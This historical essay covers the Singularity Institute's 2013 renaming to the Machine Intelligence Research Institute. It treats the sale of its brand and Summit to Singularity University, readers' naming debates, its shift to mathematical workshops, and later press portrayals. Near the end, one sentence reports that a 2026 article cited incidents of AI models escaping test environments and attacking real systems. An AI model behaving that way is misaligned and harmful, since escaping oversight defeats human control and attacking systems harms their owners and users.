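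Kruel had not asked the researchers for their opinion of the institute, so few gave one. Richard Loosemore, who considered research on AI risk "absolutely essential", accused the institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute of a "monomaniacal" devotion to techniques that made safe AI impossible. Eray Ozkural did not think friendly AI was a big concern, but he thought the institute was useful because it drew attention to ethics in AI research. Kruel also quoted an unnamed expert who knew the institute's goals and joked about the lack of questions on paperclips. Making paperclips was the institute's supporters' favorite example of a harmless-sounding goal for an AI.

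The warmest praise is second-hand. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, had urged other developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn was a supporter and had good reason to remember this remark, but it shows that at least one researcher at a major company had paid attention to Yudkowsky and been impressed.

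These views come from people who chose to answer a stranger's email, so they can't show how common each opinion was. But they suggest that the association with Kurzweil went beyond the institute's name. When Kruel asked Michael Dyer, a professor who worked on language understanding, when human-level AI would arrive, Dyer referred him to *The Singularity Is Near* and added at least fifty years to Kurzweil's date. Peter Gacs, a theoretical computer scientist, had only glanced at LessWrong and had not read Kurzweil's books, but he guessed that the books had influenced both the site and Kruel's questions.

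## Confusion with Singularity University and the sale of the brand

In September 2008 Kurzweil helped found a school called Singularity University in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute had already been using the word "Singularity" for eight years. In 2012 the institute sold its name and its conference to the school.

### What the university taught

According to the school's FAQ, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, an exploratory meeting took place in November 2007, and NASA's Ames research center in Silicon Valley hosted a founding meeting in September 2008. Kurzweil co-founded the school with Peter Diamandis, who had set up the X Prize Foundation to run contests for new technology.

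According to its 2011 tax return, republished on the website Siviq, the university's main course was a ten-week summer programme for graduates and young professionals interested in biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and similar fields. They spent more than half of it working in teams on a solution to a global problem, which they presented to a panel at the end. Managers could take a four- or seven-day version, and doctors and investors could study how technology was changing medicine. The summer programme lost about $150,000, but the managers' courses made a surplus of about $700,000.

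Both organizations believed that technology could soon change the world drastically. The university wanted its students to understand the new technologies and use them on problems such as energy and health. The institute mostly warned about one of these technologies, AI. In *The Singularity Wars*, Fox reported that Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay". Fox thought the university had little to do with the Singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense, because it mostly taught people about the next few years' inventions. A reader replied that the university would surely disagree, since it helped people contribute to accelerating change, or at least benefit from it. Fox partly accepted this.

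The university was also much bigger. It took in about $4.4 million in 2011, compared with $946,356 for the institute, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects data from the institute's tax filings. The university spent about $168,000 on advertising, more than a sixth of the institute's total spending that year. Someone who had heard of only one organization with "Singularity" in its name had probably heard of the university.

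### How often people confused them

The institute's supporters discussed the confusion online in January 2013, after the institute announced its new name. One had seen the mistake online only once, in a British newspaper, and asked who was making it. Someone who had evidently dealt with the press for the institute answered that it happened "almost every time" they talked to anyone who didn't know either organization well, "including almost every press person".

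Other supporters reported similar confusion. One asked for a quote from Rudi Hoffman, an insurance agent known for arranging cover for people who want to be frozen after death, and found that he had mixed up the two organizations. Hoffman knew many transhumanists, so he was less likely than most people to make this mistake. Another supporter stayed with a friend in the Bay Area who claimed to know plenty of people at the institute, but the people the friend named were from the university, and the supporter had never heard of them.

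Explaining the difference did not always help. After someone at the institute told a correspondent that the university had bought the Singularity Summit from the institute, the correspondent wrote back to offer a product, still believing that the institute was the university and had just bought the summit.

"Almost every" is the impression of someone defending a decision the institute had just made. It also seems to conflict with the coverage of the 2007 and 2009 Summits, in which several reporters correctly named the institute as the organizer. But a reporter who starts out confused can be corrected before publishing. Staff who talked to strangers every week would have met far more confusion than a supporter who only read the published articles. The claim is believable as a description of those conversations, though it doesn't show that anyone thought worse of the institute after being corrected.

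### A mathematician's mistake

Some people confused the two organizations without ever speaking to the institute. On 31 January 2013, the day after the institute announced its new name, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil asked on her blog, mathbabe, what believers in the Singularity intended to do with Google, which had just hired Kurzweil. In the post, *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), she wrote that a 2010 *New York Times* article "about the Singularity Institute's opening" covered a lot of her research and described the institute's close relationship with "the Google royalty".

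The institute had opened in 2000. The *Times* article was almost certainly "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday", from June 2010, which was about the university. In *The New York Times explained*, a post on the university's blog, Ismael (2010) welcomed it as a long article featuring Singularity University but thought its focus was too narrow. The New Atlantis similarly complained that it "narrowly explores Kurzweil and the Singularity University". A LessWrong reader searched the article for the institute's name and Yudkowsky's and found neither. Google's connection was also with the university. Google was one of its original sponsors and for a time gave it $1.5 million a year, according to a later version of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*.

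The mistake affected O'Neil's argument. She found "creepy elitism" in an essay by Muehlhauser, who did run the institute and had urged readers to donate to it. She then added the university's connections with Google and concluded that a group of true believers was "infiltrating" one of the world's most powerful companies. The institute did have some links with Google: Google's research director had spoken at the last Summit, as she noted, and one of the institute's new research associates worked at the company. But these links would hardly have supported a claim that the institute's people controlled Google.

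A commenter who knew some of the institute's staff said that Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Vinge would each refuse to endorse the others' statements in O'Neil's post, but admitted that this could feel "like splitting hairs" to an outsider. Another commenter, who considered LessWrong a cult, still said that O'Neil had misrepresented the institute "rather dramatically".

This is only one blog post, and O'Neil would probably have disliked the institute anyway, since she objected to its ideas about saving the world as well as to its supposed power. But the institute was trying to recruit mathematicians that winter, and O'Neil, a mathematician, was giving other mathematicians a description of it that was partly about another organization.

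### The terms of the sale

Singularity University (2012) announced the deal on 6 December 2012. The main terms were as follows:

- The university acquired the Singularity Summit. It planned to expand the conference to cover all eight of its subject areas, only one of which was AI and robotics.
- The university also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, where the institute's website had been since July.
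- The institute would continue under a new name, which it had not yet chosen.
- The institute would remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years".
- The institute would receive money, which Muehlhauser said would help its technical research programme to grow.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explained that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not pay for daily operations. The institute was in the middle of a fundraiser and hoped to collect $115,000 that other donors would match. If supporters had thought the sale would cover its ordinary expenses, some might have chosen not to give.

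The announcement mentions only the Singularity Institute's brand, but some people overstated what was sold. The commenter who corrected O'Neil wrote that Kurzweil had "effectively bought back the Singularity trademark", and Fox wrote that the university had bought the entire "Singularity" brand. The university had already used the word in its own name for four years and didn't need the institute's permission to continue.

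Fox was delighted that the two organizations had settled the matter with money instead of a quarrel. "Coase rules!" he wrote, referring to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs little, a thing will end up with whoever values it most. Suppose, using invented figures, that the name and the Summit were worth $100,000 to the institute and $500,000 to the university, and that changing its name would cost the institute another $50,000. Both sides would then gain from any price between $150,000 and $500,000. The institute's doubts about its name made a deal easier because they lowered the price it would accept. If the staff thought the name was doing harm, they might have given it up for little more than the cost of replacing it.

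One donor, commenting on Fox's essay, was glad to see the Summit go too. The donor had found it "bizarre" that the institute gave stage time to people who didn't really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped.

### What the university may have paid

The sale price does not appear to be public. Neither organization announced it, but the institute's tax filings may contain evidence of it. The figures below come from ProPublica.

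| Year | Revenue from programmes | Sales of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | $0 |
| 2011 | $282,134 | $0 |
| 2012 | $295,086 | $332,324 |
| 2013 | $1,203 | $365,806 |
| 2014 | $6,794 | −$129,329 |

These figures don't show what the institute sold. The $332,324 in 2012 probably came mostly from the university, since the deal closed that December and the institute seems to have had little else to sell. Its investments earned only $481 that year. The 2013 figure could be a second payment, but by then the institute had more investments and may have sold some at a profit. The 2014 loss shows that the column includes more than payments for the brand. A price between about $330,000 and $700,000 would fit the filings, but this is a guess.

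The institute also gave up the Summit's income. Its programme revenue almost vanished in 2013, when there was no Summit, so nearly all of it had probably come from the conference. But the Summit had cost almost as much to run as it brought in. Even a payment at the low end of that range would have been far more than the institute could have earned from the Summit in several years.

### Who set the timing

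When Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for new names in June 2012, he was worried that the word "singularity" put people off. The institute then thought it very unlikely that it would change its name within a year, but six months later it agreed to do so, for a different reason. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the change would prevent "future confusion about the identity of the two organizations", and the December newsletter also cited "brand confusion".

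He had not necessarily changed his mind about the word, since it would have been awkward to say that the brand repelled people in a joint announcement with its buyer. He came closest when he remarked that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The new reason was also partly a result of the deal, because the institute could hardly go on using the Singularity Institute brand once the university owned it.

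A year later, in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the university had offered to acquire the Summit, the institute had decided in mid-2012 to negotiate, and the deal had closed in December. If the university had not bought the Summit, the institute would have continued to run it. "Mid-2012" is vague, so the offer could have come shortly before or after he asked for names. He also described it only as an offer for the Summit, so either side could have suggested including the brand, possibly months later.

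The institute moved its website to singularity.org that July, which suggests that it did not yet expect to give up the word. Fox joked that the new address arrived shortly before it stopped being relevant. The institute could have made the move to have more to sell, but there is no evidence of that.

On 14 November, three weeks before it announced the deal with the institute, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired Singularity Hub, a network of technology news sites. It also began converting from a nonprofit into a private company that year. The university had its own reasons to want the Summit and the brand in late 2012, unrelated to whether AI researchers took the institute seriously.

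The university's offer therefore seems to have determined when the institute changed its name. The institute's dissatisfaction with the word "Singularity" helps explain why it was willing to change the name, but had not been enough to make it act. Without the offer, the institute might have kept the name for several more years or dropped it for another reason.

The offer also affected the institute's strategy. In his review, Muehlhauser wrote that the decision to do less outreach had been conditional on selling the Summit. In the December newsletter, he presented the change to supporters as the end of one stage of the institute's work, describing twelve years of movement-building as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He may well have wanted to concentrate on research anyway, but the sale gave the institute money for it and meant the staff no longer had to run their largest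 public event.

### What became of the Summit and the brand

The institute had little to do as co-producer, because the university held no Singularity Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled one by the end of the year. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, had organized the last three summits. She left because she had moved to Michigan and the institute had sold the conference, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

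The university continued to use the name. In 2018 it raised $32 million from investors, and some of its teachers complained about its focus on profit, according to the Wikipedia article *Singularity Group*. In 2024 and 2025 it was involved in several international summits, including a "Singularity Summit Spain" in Madrid.

The institute continued to deal with Kurzweil's circle after selling the brand. In 2013 Muehlhauser reviewed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, for Kurzweil's website, and his colleague Louie Helm reviewed it for Singularity Hub, which the university now owned. Helm's review led to at least 60 purchases of the book.

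## Choosing a research institute's name

Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for alternative names in June 2012, six months before the institute agreed to give up its existing one. Those readers argued over most of the reasons the institute later gave for its choice.

Muehlhauser had some reason to think LessWrong users could help. The institute was moving its training in clear thinking into a separate organization, and a user called beoShaffer had come up with the winning name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Muehlhauser wanted to gather names for the institute itself and "do some market testing". He added that changing the name had been someone else's idea.

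### Four names and their faults

In *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, Muehlhauser offered four names he had thought of "without trying too hard", and readers found fault with each of them.

| Suggestion | What readers liked | What readers disliked |
|---|---|---|
| The Center for AI Safety | It described the institute's work most accurately | It sounded vague or childish, and newcomers might wonder why anyone needed such a center |
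| The I. J. Good Institute | It sounded the most prestigious | Hardly anyone knew who Good was |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | "Architecture" conveyed an interest in how algorithms fit together | It made people think of bridges and earthquakes |
| A.I. Impacts Research | Anyone could understand it | It read like a sentence and did not show what the institute wanted |

I. J. Good first described the intelligence explosion, so naming the institute after him would have kept its central idea without the word "singularity". But the name would have misled people who knew him only as a statistician, and one reader thought that others would see "The Good Institute" and expect philanthropy or religion. That was a drawback for an institute trying to escape jokes about the Rapture. Another reader was happy with any respectable surname.

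"The Center for AI Safety" seemed to be the favorite among the proposed names. The most dramatic proposal was CRISIS, for "Catastrophic Risks in Self Improving Software". Its inventor imagined staff explaining the acronym to strangers who asked what they did. Somebody objected that it sounded like something out of Hollywood and said, "I'd prefer bland but respectable." Seven months later the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fits that description very well.

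### "Friendly", "safety" and "artificial intelligence"

Several readers wanted to use the institute's own term, Friendly AI. One proposed the Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research, partly because its acronym, CFAIR, would sound like "fair". Others objected strongly because "friendly" was a technical term that outsiders would take literally, and might think the institute was making androids to be friends with people or doing some kind of therapy. A defender replied that even the literal reading gave people a useful rough idea of the work, and suggested testing the word on laymen, since everyone in the thread was only guessing how they would react.

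"Safety" was easier to understand, but it made one reader picture parents telling their children to fasten their seatbelts. Another asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of something that didn't exist yet. A harsh critic of the institute pointed out that some AI did exist, such as in self-driving cars, and that the institute did nothing to make it safe. This objection was fair in 2012, because an engineer who looked up a "Center for AI Safety" would have expected work on existing software and found essays about superintelligence.

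Even using "artificial intelligence" in the name was risky. One commenter warned that people in the field used the term for something much broader than what the institute worried about, and disdained its science-fiction sense. A supporter of the eventual change wrote that the term had been taboo in leading technology circles since 1992. That is an exaggeration, but AI funding had fallen sharply around then after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised, and for years afterwards many of them preferred to call their work something else.

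Some readers concluded that the institute's name should describe it less exactly. One compared it with GiveWell, which recommends whichever charities it thinks are best and would have looked biased if it had called itself "GiveToMalariaCauses". With a more general name, outsiders could see the institute's focus on AI as the result of comparing several dangers, whereas a name about Friendly AI suggested that it had started from its conclusion. Another reader thought accuracy mattered less than whether donors and prestigious employees would enjoy mentioning the name at a dinner party.

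One commenter thought almost everyone was wrong to suggest words like "safety" and "friendliness", because they reminded people of Hollywood films. The commenter wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research at a prestigious place, perhaps one connected with a university, and used "IAS", the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, as a model. Somebody proposed the Center for Advanced AI Research, but another reader noted that a name like that could alarm people who were worried about AI.

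### The case for leaving the name alone

Some readers doubted that the institute should change its name at all. They complained that the evidence consisted of anecdotes, and they also had two main arguments.

The first was that the old name had value as a brand. People had heard of the Singularity Institute, and "Singularity" at least distinguished it from the huge number of academic AI centers. One reader was right that the institute needed to consider what it would lose, though nobody in the thread could quantify it. But the reader went too far in thinking that an organization should change its name only if its brand was damaged beyond repair, since a new name can do enough good to outweigh the loss.

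One reader also argued that the name brought in recruits. People interested in accelerating change would come across the institute by accident, and some of them were clever and liked thinking about the distant future. The reader believed that Louie Helm, later the institute's deputy director, had arrived that way.

As a compromise, the same reader proposed that most of the staff start a new organization for AI risk and leave the Singularity Institute to run the Summit. Another reader found this appealing but worried about losing the Summit's revenue. The deal with Singularity University was much like this proposal. The staff who worked on AI risk left under a new name, and the Summit and the old brand stayed together, but another organization now owned both.

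The critic who had brought up self-driving cars made the more hostile argument that the institute was a group of cranks and that its old name helped the public notice this easily. The critic argued that an honest organization first changes its work and then looks for a name to describe it, whereas the institute was studying how people reacted to its name and looking for one that would bring in more money. A reader who disliked the critic's tone still agreed that replacing an organization's name with a euphemism looks suspicious.

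The AI researcher in Muehlhauser's story saw the word "Singularity" and criticized a theory that the institute did not hold. This objection would have been strong if the old name had given people accurate information, but a name that leads experts to examine the wrong argument is a poor way to detect cranks. The critic's test of an honest change is still sensible, and the institute's work did change in 2013.

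### The announcement of January 2013

When MIRI announced the new name on 30 January 2013, it expected readers to complain that the name did not describe what the institute did "in any detail". It called this "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a name should be very general because an organization's activities can change.

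The institute claimed that universities and independent research organizations had learned these lessons long ago, and gave five examples:

- the Center for Intelligent Systems at the University of California, Berkeley
- the Stanford AI Laboratory
- the Santa Fe Institute
- the Institute for Advanced Study
- the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT

One of these is the institute that the commenter had recommended as a model in June.

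The concern about changing activities was reasonable, because the institute had already had this problem. Its founders had named it after their plan to build a superintelligence, then mostly given up the plan but kept the name for years. Supporters had joked about this since at least 2008, when someone suggested making the institute "for or against" artificial intelligence, depending on which seemed wiser after some thought.

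The examples are less convincing. People respect the Stanford AI Laboratory largely because it belongs to Stanford, and the Institute for Advanced Study because Einstein and other famous scientists worked there. These organizations can use plain names because readers already have a reason to trust them. A small nonprofit does not gain the same reputation by choosing a similar name.

Research centers on the same subject had also done well with more explicit names. Oxford had its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and a group at Cambridge was setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In explaining its strategy that April, MIRI (2013) said that the two centers had a prestige it could not match and pointed to CSER's press coverage the previous November. Despite Cambridge's prestige, some of that coverage was sensational. One headline listed in the Singularity Institute's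 December newsletter began "Killer robots?"

The name also had practical advantages. The institute thought "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and it had obtained the address intelligence.org, though not miri.org. A supporter who searched for the acronym found a *Star Trek* episode called "Miri", about a planet where a disease has killed all the adults. The staff said they had known nothing about the plot.

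### What the market research can show

The institute said it chose the name "after much discussion and market research", but it does not seem to have published the research. In its announcement, the institute said it had asked researchers and reported two of their opinions, but it did not say how many people it asked, how it found them, which names they compared, or how many disagreed.

These details matter because the sample could have been very small. Suppose the institute had asked ten researchers and seven disliked narrow names. Even if it had picked the ten at random, the share of all researchers who disliked them could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

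The institute probably did not pick the researchers at random. They were commenting on how it would feel to work there, so they may have been people who could imagine doing so. Such people can give good advice about what would embarrass them in front of colleagues, but they are not the people the old name had driven away. To measure that loss, the institute could have sent the same summary of its work to two similar groups of AI researchers, one under the old name and one under a neutral name, and compared the replies. There is no sign that it did this.

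The research may therefore have helped the institute choose between new names, but it does not show how much harm the old one had done. It does show that the institute cared most about researchers' opinions. In 1999 Yudkowsky had hoped to win over internet tycoons and science-fiction fans, but in 2013 the institute justified its new name by what researchers thought of it.

### Reading the name word by word

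The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for how people separate science from non-science to gain or protect authority. They do this with arguments, job titles, writing styles and the names of organizations. Eric Horvitz was doing boundary-work, whether he meant to or not, when he compared technology enthusiasts with people who expect the Rapture and said that computer scientists needed to respond to them. With its new name, the institute tried to place itself among the scientists.

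"Machine" replaced "artificial". One reader had complained in June that "machine" was too reminiscent of robots. Another liked the word because "machine learning" had made statistics sound exciting. After the announcement, a supporter thought that "machine intelligence" sounded less worn than "artificial intelligence" and suggested a general intellect more than programs for particular tasks. The institute cared about the general kind of AI, but most people would probably not notice the difference between the two terms.

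The new name kept "Intelligence" from the old one. The word also appears in "intelligence explosion", so people who already knew the institute's argument could connect the new name to that idea, though a newcomer would not.

"Research" was the biggest claim in the new name, and it described what the institute was trying to become better than what it had been. In his review of 2013 for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had put most of its effort into outreach from 2006 until early 2013. At the end of 2013, one of its five full-time employees was a researcher, and the other four, including Muehlhauser, ran the organization. He defended this ratio by arguing that people who can run an office are easier to find than people who can do research on Friendly AI, and that office staff save the researchers from organizing events and applying for grants. The institute also paid for research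 by people outside its full-time staff.

"Institute" also stayed, perhaps because it suits almost any organization that wants to sound scholarly without belonging to a university.

By dropping "Singularity", the institute removed any hint of Kurzweil, immortality or a predicted date in the 2040s from its name. But the new name didn't show that the institute considered advanced AI dangerous. Someone who saw only the name would probably have guessed that the institute was trying to build intelligent machines, which is roughly what its founders had wanted in 2000.

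Boundary-work can be dishonest, as when a company gives its salesmen white coats, but it can also accompany real changes in how people work. Muehlhauser had been interested in both how the institute looked and how it worked since before he joined the staff. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled arguing in March 2011 that the institute should publish in mainstream journals, partly because it would "look a lot more credible" and partly because other researchers would find the problems easier to understand. The second would be an improvement even if nobody's opinion of the institute changed.

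### From one big conference to small workshops

With CFAR teaching rationality and the Summit sold, the institute was left with research. It spent dozens of hours between January and March planning what to do next and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. It decided to do less public outreach, partly because FHI and CSER were better placed to do it, and to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

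In March, Muehlhauser told supporters that Michael Anissimov, the media director, had left in January because of the sale and the new approach to publicity. The institute moved to a larger office two and a half blocks from Berkeley's campus. According to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the new website's home page prominently featured research and the institute's advisers. The Summit videos went into an archive accessible through the "About" page.

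MIRI said it chose mathematics partly because it could get academic "traction" more easily. The institute's work on how AI might develop was speculative, drew on several fields, and relied on assumptions that many researchers did not share. A mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem, and might enjoy working on it without caring about AI. That autumn, Muehlhauser gave the same reason in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He also thought technical problems attracted cleverer people, who might then take an interest in the wider questions.

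At the first workshop, in November 2012, Yudkowsky and three mathematicians, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent a week on a problem about self-reference. A sentence like "this sentence is false" leads to a contradiction whether we assume it is true or false. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that, because of such sentences, a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. An AI that needs to judge its own reasoning would run into the same difficulty.

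The group replaced truth with probability. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half", and suppose a system knows its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect.

1. If it gives G a probability of 0.4, it is certain that the probability is below one half. G is then certainly true, so its probability should have been 1.
2. If it gives G a probability of 0.6, it is certain that the probability is above one half. G is then certainly false, so its probability should have been 0.
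3. If it gives G a probability of exactly one half, there is no contradiction. The system knows that the probability is extremely close to one half, but cannot tell whether it is just below.

So the system can make statements about its own beliefs as long as it is never perfectly sure what they are. A logician could find this interesting without having heard of the intelligence explosion. When the institute posted a draft of one of its recent results, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, commented within hours. He could judge the mathematics for himself, and nothing suggests that he would have stayed away if the institute had kept its old name.

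The institute held five more workshops in 2013:

| Month | Participants | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory |
| November (in Oxford) | 11 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves |
| December | 13 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves |

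A recurring problem was the "Löbian obstacle", named after Löb's theorem in logic. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will behave well would therefore have trouble proving this about a version that reasons the same way.

In all, 35 different researchers took part, compared with the 1,000 or so people who had been coming to the Summit. The institute expected a workshop for four to eight people to cost about $5,000, so it could have held about twenty workshops for the $101,577 that the 2007 Summit cost.

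Almost all of the 35 participants were under 30. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, but only three were assistant professors or above. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review that he needed to attract more experienced people. The top researchers he talked to most often complained that the institute's work was not formal or clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding, a problem that a new name could not help with.

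### What the institute published

The December workshop alone led to seven technical reports. Muehlhauser, judging his own organization, had the impression that it had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years together. The increase came partly from writing more of the research down, since he thought Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than the institute made in 2013 but had left much of it unpublished. In 2014 MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports and hired two research fellows.

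The institute also went on writing about how AI might develop. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) counts the following:

- 4 papers that the institute published itself
- 4 papers written for journals, of which journals had so far accepted two
- 4 chapters in a peer-reviewed book
- 23 blog posts of analysis, 9 of them in depth
- 16 interviews with experts

The academic publisher Springer was still willing to put "singularity" on the cover of a peer-reviewed book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, in 2013, though the chapters dated from 2011 and 2012, before the institute changed its name. Muehlhauser had acknowledged in June 2012 that the word often meant an intelligence explosion in technical writing. Some academics evidently did not mind the word, at least in the title of a book they contributed to once, but an employer's name goes on every paper and business card.

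### Did anything change besides the name?

Supporters mostly welcomed the change, though few were excited by it. One called the name "adequate". Another disliked it but suspected this was nostalgia. Somebody suggested imagining that the institute had always been called MIRI and had just announced that it would become the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This is a good way to separate attachment to the old name from its merits, and few people would probably have recommended that change. It leaves out the difficulty of switching, but the institute had to switch anyway.

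A more skeptical supporter remarked that the new name sounded technical rather than futuristic, but that the same people were still doing the same things. This was largely true on the day of the announcement, when Yudkowsky was still the main thinker, Muehlhauser was still the director, and the institute said that its mission remained the same. By the end of the year, the same people were still in charge, but the institute had stopped running a large conference and started running workshops. In this respect it passed the test that its harsh critic had proposed, although it had announced the name while still planning much of the work.

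The objection that the name hid the institute's purpose is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's view of that purpose had hardly softened. That autumn he told Karnofsky and others that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem of making AI friendly, "so our mission: just go do it". A mathematician could not have guessed this mission from the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but anyone thinking of working there would have found out quickly, because the institute explained its views openly on its website. The name only delayed the discovery until people had seen some of the institute's work. The institute wanted that delay because people who heard "Singularity" first had sometimes stopped reading.

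The neutral name also had a drawback. According to MIRI's review, many of the institute's problems could pass as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science, but the people who contributed most thought of their work as research on Friendly AI. Others could work all day on something closely related that turned out to be useless for the institute's purpose. A neutral name might persuade a cautious logician to look at a problem, but someone still had to explain why the problem mattered.

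According to MIRI's review of its outreach, its new website averaged 28,613 visitors a month between March and December 2013, roughly double the old site's average of 14,843 in its last eight months. Little of this increase can be confidently attributed to the new name, because the institute had also redesigned the site and was publishing more on it. An event in April to celebrate the relaunch attracted about 65 people, most of them close friends of the institute. MIRI invited several major journalists, but no major story resulted.

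### Who took the rejected names

At least two of Muehlhauser's four suggested names later reappeared. The institute went on to fund the forecasting project AI Impacts, according to doc.surf's *machine intelligence research institute*. A reader in the June thread had proposed shortening "A.I. Impacts Research" to "AI Impacts".

In 2022, ten years later, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco took the favorite name, Center for AI Safety. The following May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed its one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. By then, probably few people in the field thought "AI safety" sounded childish. The readers who complained in 2012 that it did may have been right at the time, when there was little AI for most people to worry about.

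One of those readers had preferred "AI Safety Institute". The British government gave that name to a new body in November 2023 and changed it to "AI Security Institute" fifteen months later.

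## How outsiders described the institute after 2013

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, but Barrat had evidently got to know the institute before it changed its name. In an extract reprinted in Greater Kashmir's *Looking into the Future*, he introduces Michael Vassar as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes that MIRI organizes the Singularity Summit every year. Neither was true once the institute had that name, because Vassar left in 2012 and the institute had already sold the Summit. Barrat seems to have updated the name but not the rest of the description, including a remark that some of the Summit's speakers thought the institute was "an apocalyptic techno cult".

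### Six descriptions

Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a much longer portrait in Harper's Magazine, recalls a New York conference in June 2013 whose Russian backer wanted to speed up "cybernetic immortality". Vassar, by then at MetaMed, struck up a conversation with Frank in the lobby. A month later Frank was in the institute's Berkeley office, where young men sprawled on beanbags among whiteboards half covered with equations. The institute had dropped the word "Singularity" less than five months before the conference, but Frank still found the institute through an event where Kurzweil was the keynote speaker.

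Frank used the old name several times and called Vassar an "eschatologist" among "the acolytes of eternal life". He treated the institute, LessWrong, CFAR, Thiel's money and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as parts of one scene. He explained clearly that an AI could kill people out of indifference, but he thought the institute owed its support at least as much to Yudkowsky's gift for persuasion as to technical skill.

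The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American's blog network in 2016, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He admitted that an earlier interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Muehlhauser's examples of this mistake were anonymous. Horgan did not say whether the institute's name had caused his own.

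Horgan opened the interview by naming Yudkowsky and Francis Collins as examples of smart people who believe preposterous things. Collins, a geneticist, then ran the National Institutes of Health and believes that Jesus rose from the dead. When Horgan asked how Yudkowsky's Singularity differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky gave eleven answers. In the last, he said that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it. The interview's headline and subheading still used the word.

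Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, used an analogy to explain the problem with the word "singularity". She was confident that driverless trucks would replace human drivers, but if people used the word "robotruckism" for that prediction together with a lot of economic and social theories, she would hesitate to say she believed in it. Similarly, she expected an intelligence explosion but was less sure of the other ideas associated with the singularity.

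In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell published an essay in The Economist about the quarrel between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up. His *The Singularity is Nigh!* described both sides as cults. In September 2026 the Brazilian business magazine Exame interviewed Nate Soares, the institute's president, for *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* ("If I'm right, there will be no survivors"). A month later, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reported on another interview with him.

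| Piece | Old name | Kurzweil | Religion | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat's book (extract), 2013 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Frank, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horgan, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Farrell, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exame, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| IBTimes UK, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

Six pieces are not a representative sample, and they are very different kinds of writing. Frank had enough space to describe a whole social world and Farrell traced where ideas came from, whereas the 2026 articles are short and mostly report what Soares thinks. But the 2026 reporters also had less need to mention Kurzweil. Exame's reporter could explain the danger by citing recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems.

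### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

On 6 September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, which Karnofsky ran and which had begun as part of GiveWell. The same day, Karnofsky (2016) published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, in which one of the issues was the dangers of advanced AI. In 2012 he had argued that withholding money from the institute would probably do more good than giving it.

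He explained his reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard of the institute, many of the people he spoke to found its views "wacky" and "silly", and he assumed there was a reason. By 2012 he believed that some community of computer scientists must have strong arguments against the institute but wasn't bothering to make them.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's subject, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

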